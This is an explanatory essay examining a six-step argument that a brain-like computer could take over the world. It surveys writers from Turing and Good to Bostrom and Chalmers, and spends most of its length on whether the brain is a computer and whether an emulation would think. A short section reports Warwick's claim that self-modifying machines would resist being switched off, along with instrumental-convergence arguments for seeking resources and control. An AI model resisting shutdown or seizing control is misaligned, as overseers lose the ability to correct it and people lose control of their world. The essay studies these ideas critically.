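# The argument that a brain-like computer could take over the world, and the objections to it

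## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

The argument that a brain-like computer could take over the world has two parts. The first is that the human brain is a kind of computer, so engineers could in principle build a machine that does whatever a brain does. The second is that such a machine would become more capable than its makers, gather resources and end up in control. This outcome is called AI takeover, a lasting loss of human control over the world's main resources and decisions to AI systems. Computer scientists, philosophers and futurists have put forward parts of the argument since the middle of the twentieth century, some as a warning and others as a hope.

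A neuron is a cell that sends electrical signals, and a synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for turning an input into an output, such as the method for long division taught in school. A computer program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can follow.

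### The six steps

In full, the chain has six premises and a conclusion.

1. The brain is a computer.
2. So a computer could think as a brain does.
3. People can build such a machine.
4. The machine would surpass people.
5. It would seek resources and control.
6. It would succeed.

Conclusion: if people build such a machine, the result is an AI takeover.

Step 1 rests on computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation which the brain carries out. A computationalist holds that neurons and synapses produce thought by processing signals according to rules, and not merely that a scientist could describe them with equations. (Meteorologists describe storms with equations, and nobody concludes that a storm is calculating.)

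The inference in step 2 also depends on functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of what it does rather than what it is made of. For a functionalist, a chip that did exactly what a neuron does would support thought just as well. Someone could accept step 1 but reject this inference because they believe thinking needs living tissue as well as the right computation.

Step 3 is about engineering rather than principle, and what it requires depends on the kind of machine. For a copy of a brain, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) list the requirements in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop. They assume that somewhere between single atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which finer events make no difference to larger ones. They call this scale separation. They also assume that scientists can understand the brain's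 parts at that level well enough to model them, that people could build a computer able to run the model, and that the model can leave out most of the body. They accept that emulating a brain would be infeasible if scale separation failed at every level.

Step 4 requires that intelligence above the human level be possible, and that the machine or its makers have some way to reach it. A machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work is called a superintelligence.

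The first four steps concern the machine's ability. Step 5 concerns its motive, and defenders of this step have to explain why a machine would seek resources and control. Step 6 concerns opposition from governments, companies and other AI systems, which would have their own resources and reasons to resist. For a takeover to succeed and last, the machine's advantage would have to be large enough, or its opponents slow or divided enough.

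### Copying a brain, or borrowing its principles

Discussions of "a computer like a brain" often confuse two different machines. A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Its makers would scan a particular brain very finely and turn the scan into software that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Designers of brain-like AI build a new machine using principles taken from the brain, such as large networks of simple units that work in parallel and learn from reward, without copying any individual's brain.

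The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a program on a modern laptop can emulate an old games console closely enough to run its games. It means more than simulation. A simulation is a computer model that reproduces a system's outputs, whether or not it works inside as the system does. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in symbols. Suppose a brain is in state x(t) at time t and receives inputs I. Its next state and its output are then

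x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A computer model has its own states X(t), a rule F for moving between them, and a rule G for producing outputs. The model simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain if F also matches the brain's rule f when the states of the two systems are paired one to one. The model's outputs are then right because its states change as the brain's do, and not because of a lucky choice of G. Read strictly, the definition would exclude brains, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which two runs from almost identical starting points soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the noise already present in a brain.

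*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday illustration. If a language model, a program that learns to produce text from examples, were trained on one person's diary, it could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

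At step 3, the two machines require nearly opposite kinds of knowledge. An emulation needs a huge amount of data about one brain. Zanichelli and colleagues name three capabilities: recording the activity of neurons in a living brain, mapping the neurons and their connections (a map called a connectome), and running the resulting model with a real or virtual body and surroundings. An emulation does not need a theory of intelligence. If engineers had a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, they might reproduce a mind without anyone knowing how the parts produce one. Sandberg and Bostrom concede, however, that the project needs some understanding of function, if only to know which data to collect.

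To build brain-like AI, designers have to know which features of the brain matter for intelligence and which are accidents of biology. They don't need a scan or connectome of any individual's brain. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

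The difference matters just as much at step 5. In the scale of success that Sandberg and Bostrom propose, an emulation of an individual brain keeps most of that person's memories and skills, and it would presumably keep the person's motives as well. A defender of step 5 can then appeal to familiar human traits, such as ambition and fear of death, and needs no theory of machine goals. The difficulty is to say why this particular person, whom the makers could choose, would reach for control of the world when most people never do. (The same scale has a lower rung, a "species generic" emulation with the full range of human behaviour but nobody's personality in particular. Its motives would be human in kind, though harder to predict from anyone's life history.)

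A brain-like AI's goals would come from its design and training, since it has no donor. Designers who borrowed the brain's way of learning could leave out hunger, rivalry and the fear of death. To defend step 5 for such a machine, someone must argue either that the borrowed principles would bring human-like drives with them, or that the machine's other goals would lead to the same result. The second idea is usually called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Similarity to the brain can also count against step 5. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values.

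### Where the chain comes from

Hardly anyone has defended all six steps as a single argument. Writers have asserted different parts of it for different purposes. But critics who call the story a fantasy often have the bare six-step version in mind.

The comparison is as old as the electronic computer. Newspapers in the 1940s called the first large machines "electronic brains", and in 1949 the American computer scientist Edmund Berkeley published a popular book called *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N*, an essay on computers on screen, describes how film and television kept the image going. In the comedy *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), a scientist shows three senators a naval computer with a "cortex" and "electronic nerves", but gives a qualified no when they ask whether it can think. The metaphor likens the computer to a brain, whereas step 1 of the argument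 is the reverse claim, that the brain is a computer.

Serious forecasts of thinking machines go back to the same decade. According to the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of discussion notes on Nick Bostrom's later book, early forecasters were often optimistic about the date and seldom considered whether human-level AI would pose a risk. Alan Turing was an exception, and said in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and should be expected to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list Turing's papers of 1950 and 1951 first among earlier discussions of the subject, followed by Good's work.

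Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker, returned to the idea for more than two decades. In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he said that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Later writers made this mechanism central to step 4. Good thought the explosion might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

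Good (1962) gave his most brain-like version of the argument three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested that clever programming might not be enough, and that engineers might have to build a machine with a structure like the brain's, joining random-looking networks that did much of their work in parallel to the features of an ordinary computer. Its teachers would train it like a baby, by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by talking to it. He guessed that the hard part would be reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, reaching a baby's would be mainly a matter of expense, and a baby Newton's would cost only a little more. People could then teach the machine how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good put the date at 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling,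 but thought the odds were against it. He wanted a single machine of this kind, under the control of the United Nations.

The 1965 paper gave the argument its best-known form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines still, and people would fall far behind in an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. By 1970 he was more concerned about the dangers and proposed an association to deal with them (Good 1970).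 So he asserted steps 3 and 4 and treated steps 5 and 6 as possibilities that good design might prevent.

The roboticist Hans Moravec asserted steps 1 to 4 in *Mind Children* (1988) and welcomed the future he expected to follow. He estimated the brain's computing power, described a surgeon transferring a mind into a machine piece by piece, and saw intelligent robots as humanity's descendants, who would inherit the world without having to seize it. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) covers the same four steps, with brain emulation on ordinary computers as a main route. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, which would avoid the contest described in steps 5 and 6.

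Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, came closer than either of them to stating the whole chain of steps. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and that a takeover would then be almost inevitable. He supported step 5 with a kind of selection argument, in which self-modifying machines that drift towards a "will to survive" are the ones that resist being switched off. Meanwhile, he argued, commercial pressure and arms races would push people to hand over more and more to machines. According to the publisher's blurb, robots were already at the level of insects and would reach the level of cats within five years, and machines would be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty years.

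Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the most careful treatment of steps 4 to 6. Bostrom treats brain emulation as one of several routes to superintelligence, so much of his argument does not depend on step 1. He argues that if people build a superintelligence, their fate could come to depend on it, as the fate of gorillas now depends on people, unless they first solve the problem of controlling it. The economist Robin Hanson has written instead about how emulation could lead to an economy of copied minds.

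### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the clearest statement of steps 1 to 3 in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and argues as follows.

- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
- (iii) If they emulate it, there will be AI.
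- (iv) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Biology suggests that every other organ is a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception.

Two arguments support premise (ii). The first is that a computer could in principle simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and simulating all of a machine's processes at that level would emulate the machine. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and modelling biological systems, with no limit in sight. "Before long" here means within centuries, whereas Good expected his machine by 2000 and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030.

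Premise (iii) follows largely from definitions. Chalmers defines emulating a brain as simulating its internal processes in enough detail to replicate its approximate patterns of behaviour. For this argument he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so a system that behaves roughly as a human does has human-level intelligence. He sets aside whether the emulation would be conscious or understand anything, because he thinks systems that produce superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they really think.

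The conclusion includes the words "absent defeaters" because intelligent systems might have the capacity to create other intelligent systems but not use it. A defeater is anything that stops them from using it, such as a nuclear war or a decision to forbid the research. The argument only goes as far as human-level intelligence, and Chalmers needs separate premises to get from there to anything greater.

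Each premise has well-known opponents. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal mathematical systems, to argue that people are more than machines, which would make (i) false. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose opposed (ii), holding that no computational machine could emulate human thinking. John Searle and Ned Block opposed (iii), denying that an emulation would have a mind just by being an emulation.

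Premise (i) corresponds to step 1, premise (iii) to step 2 and premise (ii) to step 3, but Chalmers importantly writes "machine" where step 1 has "computer". He points out that Penrose, who denies that the brain runs an algorithm, still regards it as a mechanical system that depends on unusual quantum processes, and that engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same processes. Somebody who rejects step 1 can therefore accept premise (i), because "machine" in Chalmers's sense covers more than computers.

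## Is the brain a computer?

The claim that the brain is a computer can mean at least four things, and people who make it often have a different meaning in mind from people who deny it.

- The resemblance claim: the brain is like a computer in some useful respects.
- The simulation claim: a computer could calculate what a brain will do.
- The computation claim: the brain itself carries out computations.
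- The architecture claim: the brain has the same basic design as an ordinary computer, with a stored program that a processor runs one step at a time.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A computer can calculate where Mars will be next year, although Mars doesn't compute anything. Engineers once built analogue computers that had no stored program. Computationalists take step 1 of the takeover argument to be the computation claim.

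### Resemblance, and Caplan's fallacy

Comparisons between the brain and the latest technology have a poor record. The psychologist Gary Marcus defends the comparison with computers in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (2015), but he begins by listing earlier failures: Descartes thought of the brain as a hydraulic pump, Freud compared it to a steam engine, and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram likened it to a holographic store. Epstein, also a psychologist, gives a longer list in his 2016 essay *The empty brain*, starting with clay and a divine spirit, and he expects the computer comparison to be abandoned too. This record is a reason for suspicion, but some comparisons with machines are literally correct, and Marcus points out that the heart really is a pump.

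The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues in *Brains as Computers* (2022) that comparing the brain to a computer seems to connect mind and brain only because the vocabulary of computing was borrowed from descriptions of the mind. In the seventeenth century a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and engineers later described their machines in mental terms such as "memory". People still talk this way when they say that a laptop is sleeping, an example from *The brain is a computer is a brain* (2021). Chirimuuta, in *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, accepts the analogy but holds that the similarities depend on what a researcher is trying to do, and are not properties that brains and computers share regardless of who is looking.

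The resemblance claim is hard to deny when it is this modest, but very little follows from it. In a 2012 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan gave the name "metaphorical fallacy" to reasoning that X is metaphorically Y, Y is literally Z, and therefore X is literally Z. For example, cars are mechanical horses and horses eat oats, so cars eat oats. Caplan accused his friend Robin Hanson of committing this fallacy by arguing that the mind is a computer and people can upload a computer's data to another computer, so they can upload a mind. By the same logic, Caplan said, a mind would overheat if its fan broke. He objected only to the argument and allowed that Hanson's conclusion might be true.

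The six-step chain would contain this fallacy if step 1 were only the resemblance claim. But Hanson's actual argument, which a reader quoted in reply to Caplan, starts from emulating a brain, not from a metaphor. Scientists would model the brain's small units, such as cells or synapses, record the state and connections of every unit in one brain, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson expects a good enough model to exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and because brain states are stable under small disturbances.

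Simulating a brain does not require the brain to be a computer. Another reader compared it to work on oil wells, where engineers scan the cavern around a drill bit, reconstruct it in a computer and predict how sound will behave there. No one thinks the cavern is a computer. But a running model of a brain would be a program, so its owners could copy it or move it to faster hardware whether or not the brain itself is a computer.

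### Could a computer calculate what a brain does?

Hanson's argument relies on the simulation claim, which even some famous critics of computationalism accept. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle separated the title question from two others. He denied that the mind is a program, based on his earlier Chinese room argument, which concerns understanding. But he thought it obvious that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations. He relied on Church's thesis, which implies that a computer can simulate anything that someone can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. He said a computer could simulate a brain in the same sense as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market.

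This sense is fairly weak, because Searle requires only some description of the brain that can be simulated, and a very coarse one would qualify. Weather models are simulations even though their forecasts go wrong after a week or two. The takeover argument requires a description that people could find and run, and that is detailed enough for the model to plan, talk and solve problems about as well as a person does. Penrose is the best-known critic who denies that any algorithm could do this. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, leaves open the possibility that the causal organisation behind the mind is continuous or even non-computable. Continuity alone would be a minor problem, since a digital computer can approximate a continuous process to within the brain's own noise.

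Epstein objects that even a snapshot of all 86 billion neurons in a brain would mean nothing outside that brain's body. He adds that scientists might also need to know the strengths of 100 trillion connections, the states of more than 1,000 proteins at each connection point, and perhaps the owner's whole life history. Most of this is a demand for more data and a simulated body, which may well be fair. The point about life history is less convincing, because a person's past can affect what the brain does now only through the traces it has left in the brain, the body or the surroundings, and a complete enough record of the present would include those traces. Epstein gives good reasons to think the task is enormous, but not that it is impossible in principle.

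Another objection is that a simulation explains nothing. Searle remarked that a word processor simulates a typewriter, yet no sane person concludes that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. He is right that a good simulation need not reveal how the original works. But word processors do produce letters, and they largely replaced typewriters. The takeover argument is about what a machine could do, so a simulation that did what the brain does would be enough, even if it didn't explain how the brain works.

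### Is it built like an ordinary computer?

According to Marcus, scientists who resist the comparison are often thinking of the serial, stored-program machine, which holds a program in memory and carries out its steps in order. Critics point out that people don't download apps into their heads, and that nerve cells are too slow and variable to be a good match for transistors. Marcus agrees that the brain is not a Macintosh, but he thinks the standard objections only work against this one type of computer.

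The first objection Marcus considers is that brains work in parallel whereas computers work serially. But desktop computers have long had components that compute at the same time, and multicore processors and graphics chips do far more in parallel. Another objection is that brains are analogue and computers digital. But most early computers were analogue, and nobody yet knows whether the brain is analogue, digital or a mixture. Marcus accepts that current computers have no emotions, but denies that this shows that emotions don't come from computation. The amygdala, a region that modulates emotion, seems to transmit and combine signals much as other regions do. This last reply is the weakest, because he supports it by saying that transforming inputs into outputs is "pretty much" what computers do, and that description is broad enough to include a stomach.

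Marcus and two colleagues suggest starting from a different kind of computer, the field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small blocks that engineers can configure separately, so that one does arithmetic while another looks things up in a table. They propose looking for a similar stock of building blocks in the brain, such as blocks for constructing sequences, retrieving information from memory or routing it, though they don't think the brain is literally such a chip.

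Epstein argues most persuasively against the architecture claim. In a classroom exercise, he asks a student to draw a dollar bill from memory, then again with a bill in view. The first drawing is always much worse, although the student has seen thousands of bills. He concludes that the student's brain contains no stored image of a dollar bill to retrieve.

The exercise is evidence against the brain storing anything like a photograph in a file. But Epstein also accepts that seeing dollar bills changed the student's brain in a way that lets her picture one, and many neuroscientists would call that change a stored memory. Artificial neural networks run on ordinary computers, yet they hold what they have learned in a similarly diffuse way. Training adjusts the strengths of many connections, and there is usually no single place where an engineer could find a picture of a dollar bill.

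His other main example is a baseball player catching a fly ball. On what he calls the information-processing view, the player estimates the force and angle of the hit, builds an internal model of the ball's path and uses it to guide his movements. Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 1995, in which the player keeps moving so that the ball stays in a constant visual relationship to home plate and the scenery. Epstein calls this "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms". It removes the need to calculate a trajectory, but a programmer could easily give a robot the same rule. Whether a nervous system that follows the rule is computing depends on what computation is.

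### Does the brain itself compute?

The classic argument that the brain computes goes back to a 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. Their model neuron either fires (1) or stays silent (0). It fires if the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active.

A neuron with two excitatory inputs, A and B, and a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs are active, so it works as an AND gate. With a threshold of 1, the same neuron is an OR gate. The OR neuron can excite a third neuron, which also has a threshold of 1, while the AND neuron inhibits it.

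| A | B | Active inputs | AND neuron (threshold 2) | OR neuron (threshold 1) | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three neurons can add A and B. If both are 1, the AND neuron outputs 1 and the third neuron outputs 0, giving "10", which is two in binary. Larger networks of the same kinds of neurons can compute any logical function.

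The mathematician John von Neumann developed the comparison in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). He called the nervous system "prima facie digital" because a nerve cell either fires or does not. Epstein quotes this phrase against him, but "prima facie" was a qualification. Von Neumann acknowledged that little was known about the brain's role in reasoning and memory, and he noticed that nerves seem to signal intensity by how often they fire, which is closer to an analogue method.

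Brette agrees that networks of McCulloch–Pitts neurons run algorithms, but he denies that we can infer much about real neurons from this. The standard model of a real neuron's electrical activity, by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, is a set of laws relating physical quantities such as voltage. A computer can solve the model's equations in a long series of small steps, but the cell membrane doesn't go through those steps, just as planets don't run an algorithm to follow the laws of motion. To show that the brain runs algorithms, somebody would have to identify its elementary operations, and Brette thinks attempts to do so have had limited success.

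He also argues that a computer is by definition programmable, and that nothing programs the brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield could call the brain a computer in the literal sense because he believed that a separate mind programmed it. Few neuroscientists believe that now. Evolution does not literally program the brain, because it selects among random changes. A brain also cannot program itself to do just anything; a cat, for example, cannot program itself to play chess.

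This dispute is partly about the meaning of "computer". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap argued in 2022 that the two sides use the word in different senses. In computer science, they said, it means physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function. The brain fits this definition because a person with pencil, paper and enough time can follow any program. Outside computer science, people usually mean a manufactured device that processes symbols in sequence, and in that sense the brain is plainly not a computer. Richards and Lillicrap concluded that researchers should say which sense they mean and end the debate.

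Brette replied that the words "in theory" hide the difficulty. Someone could in theory wire a large enough pile of electronic components into a circuit for any computable function, but the pile is not a computer. This is a good answer to their further argument that neural networks can approximate any function. It is a weaker answer to the example of the person with the pencil, who can already follow new instructions. Brette accepts that an educated person can literally compute in this way, but he doubts that seeing, moving and deciding consist of the same kind of steps. Clearer definitions therefore resolve much of the disagreement, but not whether the brain's unconscious processes also work this way.

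Searle thought the question had no factual answer. On the textbook definition, as he read it, something is a digital computer if someone can assign 0s and 1s to its physical states so that the states change as a program requires. By that definition, he argued, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any program in the brain. The brain would therefore count as a computer, but only because nearly everything would.

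He conceded that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that 0s and 1s are not physical features like mass. A voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as one, and the brain, unlike an ordinary computer, has no user to do this. A nail computes nothing, even though we could describe it as computing how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood.

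### What it takes to run a program

Chalmers mainly replies to a more detailed argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who claimed that a rock implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. For example, one such machine simply alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so Putnam could label its states from 12:00 to 12:01 A, its states during the next minute B, and so on. By 12:07, the rock would have gone through the sequence ABABABA. He could get any other sequence by choosing different labels.

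Whoever labels the rock's states as steps of a program does all the computing. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, shows this by replacing the rock with a list of consecutive whole numbers. If step N of a program corresponds to the number N, the list "implements" the program, but the mapping only lists steps that somebody already had to work out.

Chalmers answers that a program also specifies what would happen in circumstances that never arise. A system implements the program only if the state labelled A would reliably cause the state labelled B, however the system got into A, and the same must hold for states that the system never visits. The rock fails this test because a slight change in its surroundings could have sent it into a very different state.

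He then shows that this condition is still too weak. A rock that contains a reliable clock and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever position it is put, will implement every automaton that takes no input. Adding inputs helps, but not enough. One device might always output zero, while another tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero anyway. If the first device also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it meets the formal conditions for being the prime-tester.

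Chalmers therefore uses a model with structured states, the combinatorial state automaton. Its state is a list of components, [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ], and each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. For every possible combination of components and inputs, the physical parts must cause one another to change as the rules specify. In a system contrived to meet this condition, each part would have to record the earlier state of every other part. Even with three components, such a system would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger within 100 steps. Walls don't grow like this, so Searle's wall is almost certainly not running WordStar.

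The account has unresolved problems, some of which Chalmers points out himself. The astronomically large fakes are still logically possible, and the rule about separate regions may exclude some real computers, which move data around in memory. A system can also implement several computations at once. Chalmers accepts that an observer may choose which of them to describe, but says that whether a given description fits is objective. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that simultaneous implementation undermines the further idea that the right computation is sufficient for a mind. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system matches the sequence of states that a program goes through on one run. Chalmers had already granted roughly this much. He and Bishop disagree about whether states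 that a system never enters could make a difference to its mental life, but leaving that question open does not revive the claim that a wall runs WordStar.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini deals more directly with Searle's missing user. In *Physical Computation* (2015) he argues that a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate its internal states according to a rule that ignores what those states are made of. A wall has no such function, and a stomach's function is to break down particular chemicals. Neurons may well pass the test, since what seems to matter in their signals is the rate and timing of the pulses, which another material could carry. Their function comes from biology, so the brain needs no outside user to interpret it. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that neural computation is a kind of its own, neither digital nor analogue. If they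 are right, the computation claim is true but the architecture claim is false.

Brette (2026) extends his earlier criticism in *Brains beyond computers*, where he objects to calling living things machines at all, because a machine is an artefact that someone made for a purpose using knowledge and planning. This objection counts against describing the brain as a piece of engineering, but it does not affect the emulation argument in *The Singularity*, which uses "machine" in a much broader sense.

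### Which claim the takeover argument needs

The wall is therefore a poor reason to reject the computation claim. The claim still lacks direct confirmation, because nobody has found a set of elementary operations that accounts for what brains do. But the takeover argument does not need the computation claim. If a computer model reproduced what a capable person does, it could plan, persuade and design machines whether or not neurons compute. A defender could replace step 1 with "a computer could reproduce what a brain does", which is a demanding version of the simulation claim, and go on to step 3.

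Most of the critics' objections don't refute this version. Caplan attacks inferences from resemblance, and Epstein's best evidence is against the architecture claim. Searle and Brette go further and attack the computation claim, but Searle explicitly accepts that a computer could simulate the brain, and Brette accepts that one can simulate the standard model of a neuron. An objection like Penrose's is a more serious challenge, because if he were right, no ordinary computer could do what the brain does.

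Whether the brain is a computer still affects how hard the machine would be to build. If the brain's abilities come from a modest number of computations, as Marcus hopes, designers could identify them and ignore most of the biology, which would favour brain-like AI. If the brain can only be simulated the way weather can, engineers might have to reproduce an enormous amount of detail without knowing which parts matter.

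## Would a computer that copied a brain think?

Suppose a computer ran an emulation of somebody's brain that talked, planned and solved problems much as that person does. According to step 2, the computer would think. Functionalists agree, because the emulation's states would play the same causal roles as the brain's. Some critics accept that such an emulation could exist but deny that it would understand or feel anything. Others deny that a computer could ever behave like a person.

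### The Chinese room

Searle gave the best-known objection in a 1980 article, "Minds, Brains, and Programs", and restated it in 1999 when he reviewed a book by Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. He imagines sitting in a locked room with a program for answering written questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. People outside pass him questions, which he sees only as meaningless shapes. He follows the program's instructions for handling the shapes and passes other shapes back. If the program is good enough, his answers look just like a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the program does nothing that he isn't doing, so it doesn't understand Chinese either, or at least not merely because it runs the program.

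The most common answer is that the understanding would belong to the whole system, including the program and the notes Searle makes while following it. He plays the part of a computer's processor, and nobody claims that a processor understands anything by itself. Searle replied that he could memorise the program and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His opponents say that the memorised program might support a second mind in the same head, and that questioning Searle in English would not reveal it.

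In another answer, which is closer to step 2, the program contains no rules about Chinese but copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining a man who opens and closes valves on a network of water pipes in a pattern that matches the neurons. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. This version of his argument depends on an intuition about something far outside anyone's experience. At one neuron per second, the man would need about 2,700 years to update all 86 billion neurons once. It isn't clear that people can trust their intuitions about what such a system would understand.

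Searle accepts that machines can think, but denies that running a program is enough. He calls the brain a biological machine and has no objection in principle to an artificial one made of other materials, provided it has the same power to cause consciousness. He compares this to an artificial heart, which actually pumps blood.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle argues that brains cause consciousness through particular biological processes, and that a computer model only represents those processes in symbols. Even a perfect simulation of a stomach could not digest a pizza, he points out, just as a model of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. He uses "simulation" to cover emulation as well, so he would regard a model as only a representation of thinking, however closely its internal steps matched the brain's.

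But some simulations do what they simulate. In an online discussion of the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, one participant accepts that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but asks whether a simulated calculator adds numbers and whether people can play a game on an emulated Atari console. The answer to both questions is clearly yes. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) puts cognition in the same group, arguing that an emulation of something based on information can be the real thing.

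The dispute is then about whether thinking is more like digestion or more like addition. Some kinds of thinking seem more like addition. If a simulated planner works out a route, a driver can follow it to the destination, even if, as Searle would say, the route means something only to the driver. Pain is a harder case, because nobody has shown that being in pain is anything like doing a sum. A functionalist who asserts this without argument is assuming what Searle disputes.

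### Replacing neurons one at a time

In a 1995 paper, Chalmers tried to show that consciousness also depends on organisation, not material. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person's behaviour doesn't change. The surgeon then replaces a second neuron, and a third, until the whole brain is silicon. The person still says that coffee smells good and that toothache hurts.

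If consciousness is gone by the end, it disappeared either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that a single neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none, which is hard to believe. If the loss was gradual, then at some point the person had very faint experiences but sincerely described them as vivid, although nothing was wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers thinks a rational person could not be so mistaken about their own experience. He concludes that consciousness would survive the operation.

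The robot surgeon in Moravec's *Mind Children* performs a similar operation on a patient who is awake. The patient has a button that switches a small piece of the brain between the original tissue and its simulation, and approves each replacement after noticing no difference. Penrose, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in 1990, found the passage horrific and the test unconvincing. He wrote that a patient might well not notice losing a small part of the cortex, but that as the surgeon removed more, less of the conscious self would remain to notice anything, and awareness could disappear.

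Penrose's objection to the button is a good one, because the button relies on the patient's own impression. The objection also challenges Chalmers, since Penrose finds it quite believable that experience could fade without the person noticing. Some patients with brain damage do deny that they are blind or paralysed. But doctors can detect that something is wrong with these patients, whereas Chalmers's patient would pass every test of memory and reasoning. The two men are imagining different operations, because Chalmers assumes that the chips take over the work of the removed tissue perfectly, and Penrose doesn't believe that a computer could do this.

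The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this assumption in his essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. He cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products from their own metabolism. Seth says a perfect silicon replacement would therefore need a silicon metabolism, and that only another neuron could replace a neuron seamlessly. This shows that the operation is much harder than it sounds. But a neuron affects its neighbours only through what it sends them, so a chip might only need to calculate when waste would build up, without producing any. An imperfect chip could also preserve the person's abilities, although Chalmers's argument about consciousness would then apply less neatly.

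Searle has a different answer to the gradual replacement argument. Kurzweil, who had also used the argument, pointed to cochlear implants, which already do part of the auditory system's work. Searle replied that implants are pieces of hardware with real effects on the brain, so their success does not support Kurzweil's claim that people are software. Chips in a skull do differ from a program in a data centre. To extend the argument from chips to programs, Chalmers needs his further claim that the parts of a computer running the right program really cause one another to change in the same pattern as the neurons. If that claim is true, the program has the same organisation as the chips.

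### Does consciousness need a living body?

Seth (2025) gives the most prominent recent case against conscious computers in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He argues against computational functionalism, the view that some kind of computation is sufficient for consciousness. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

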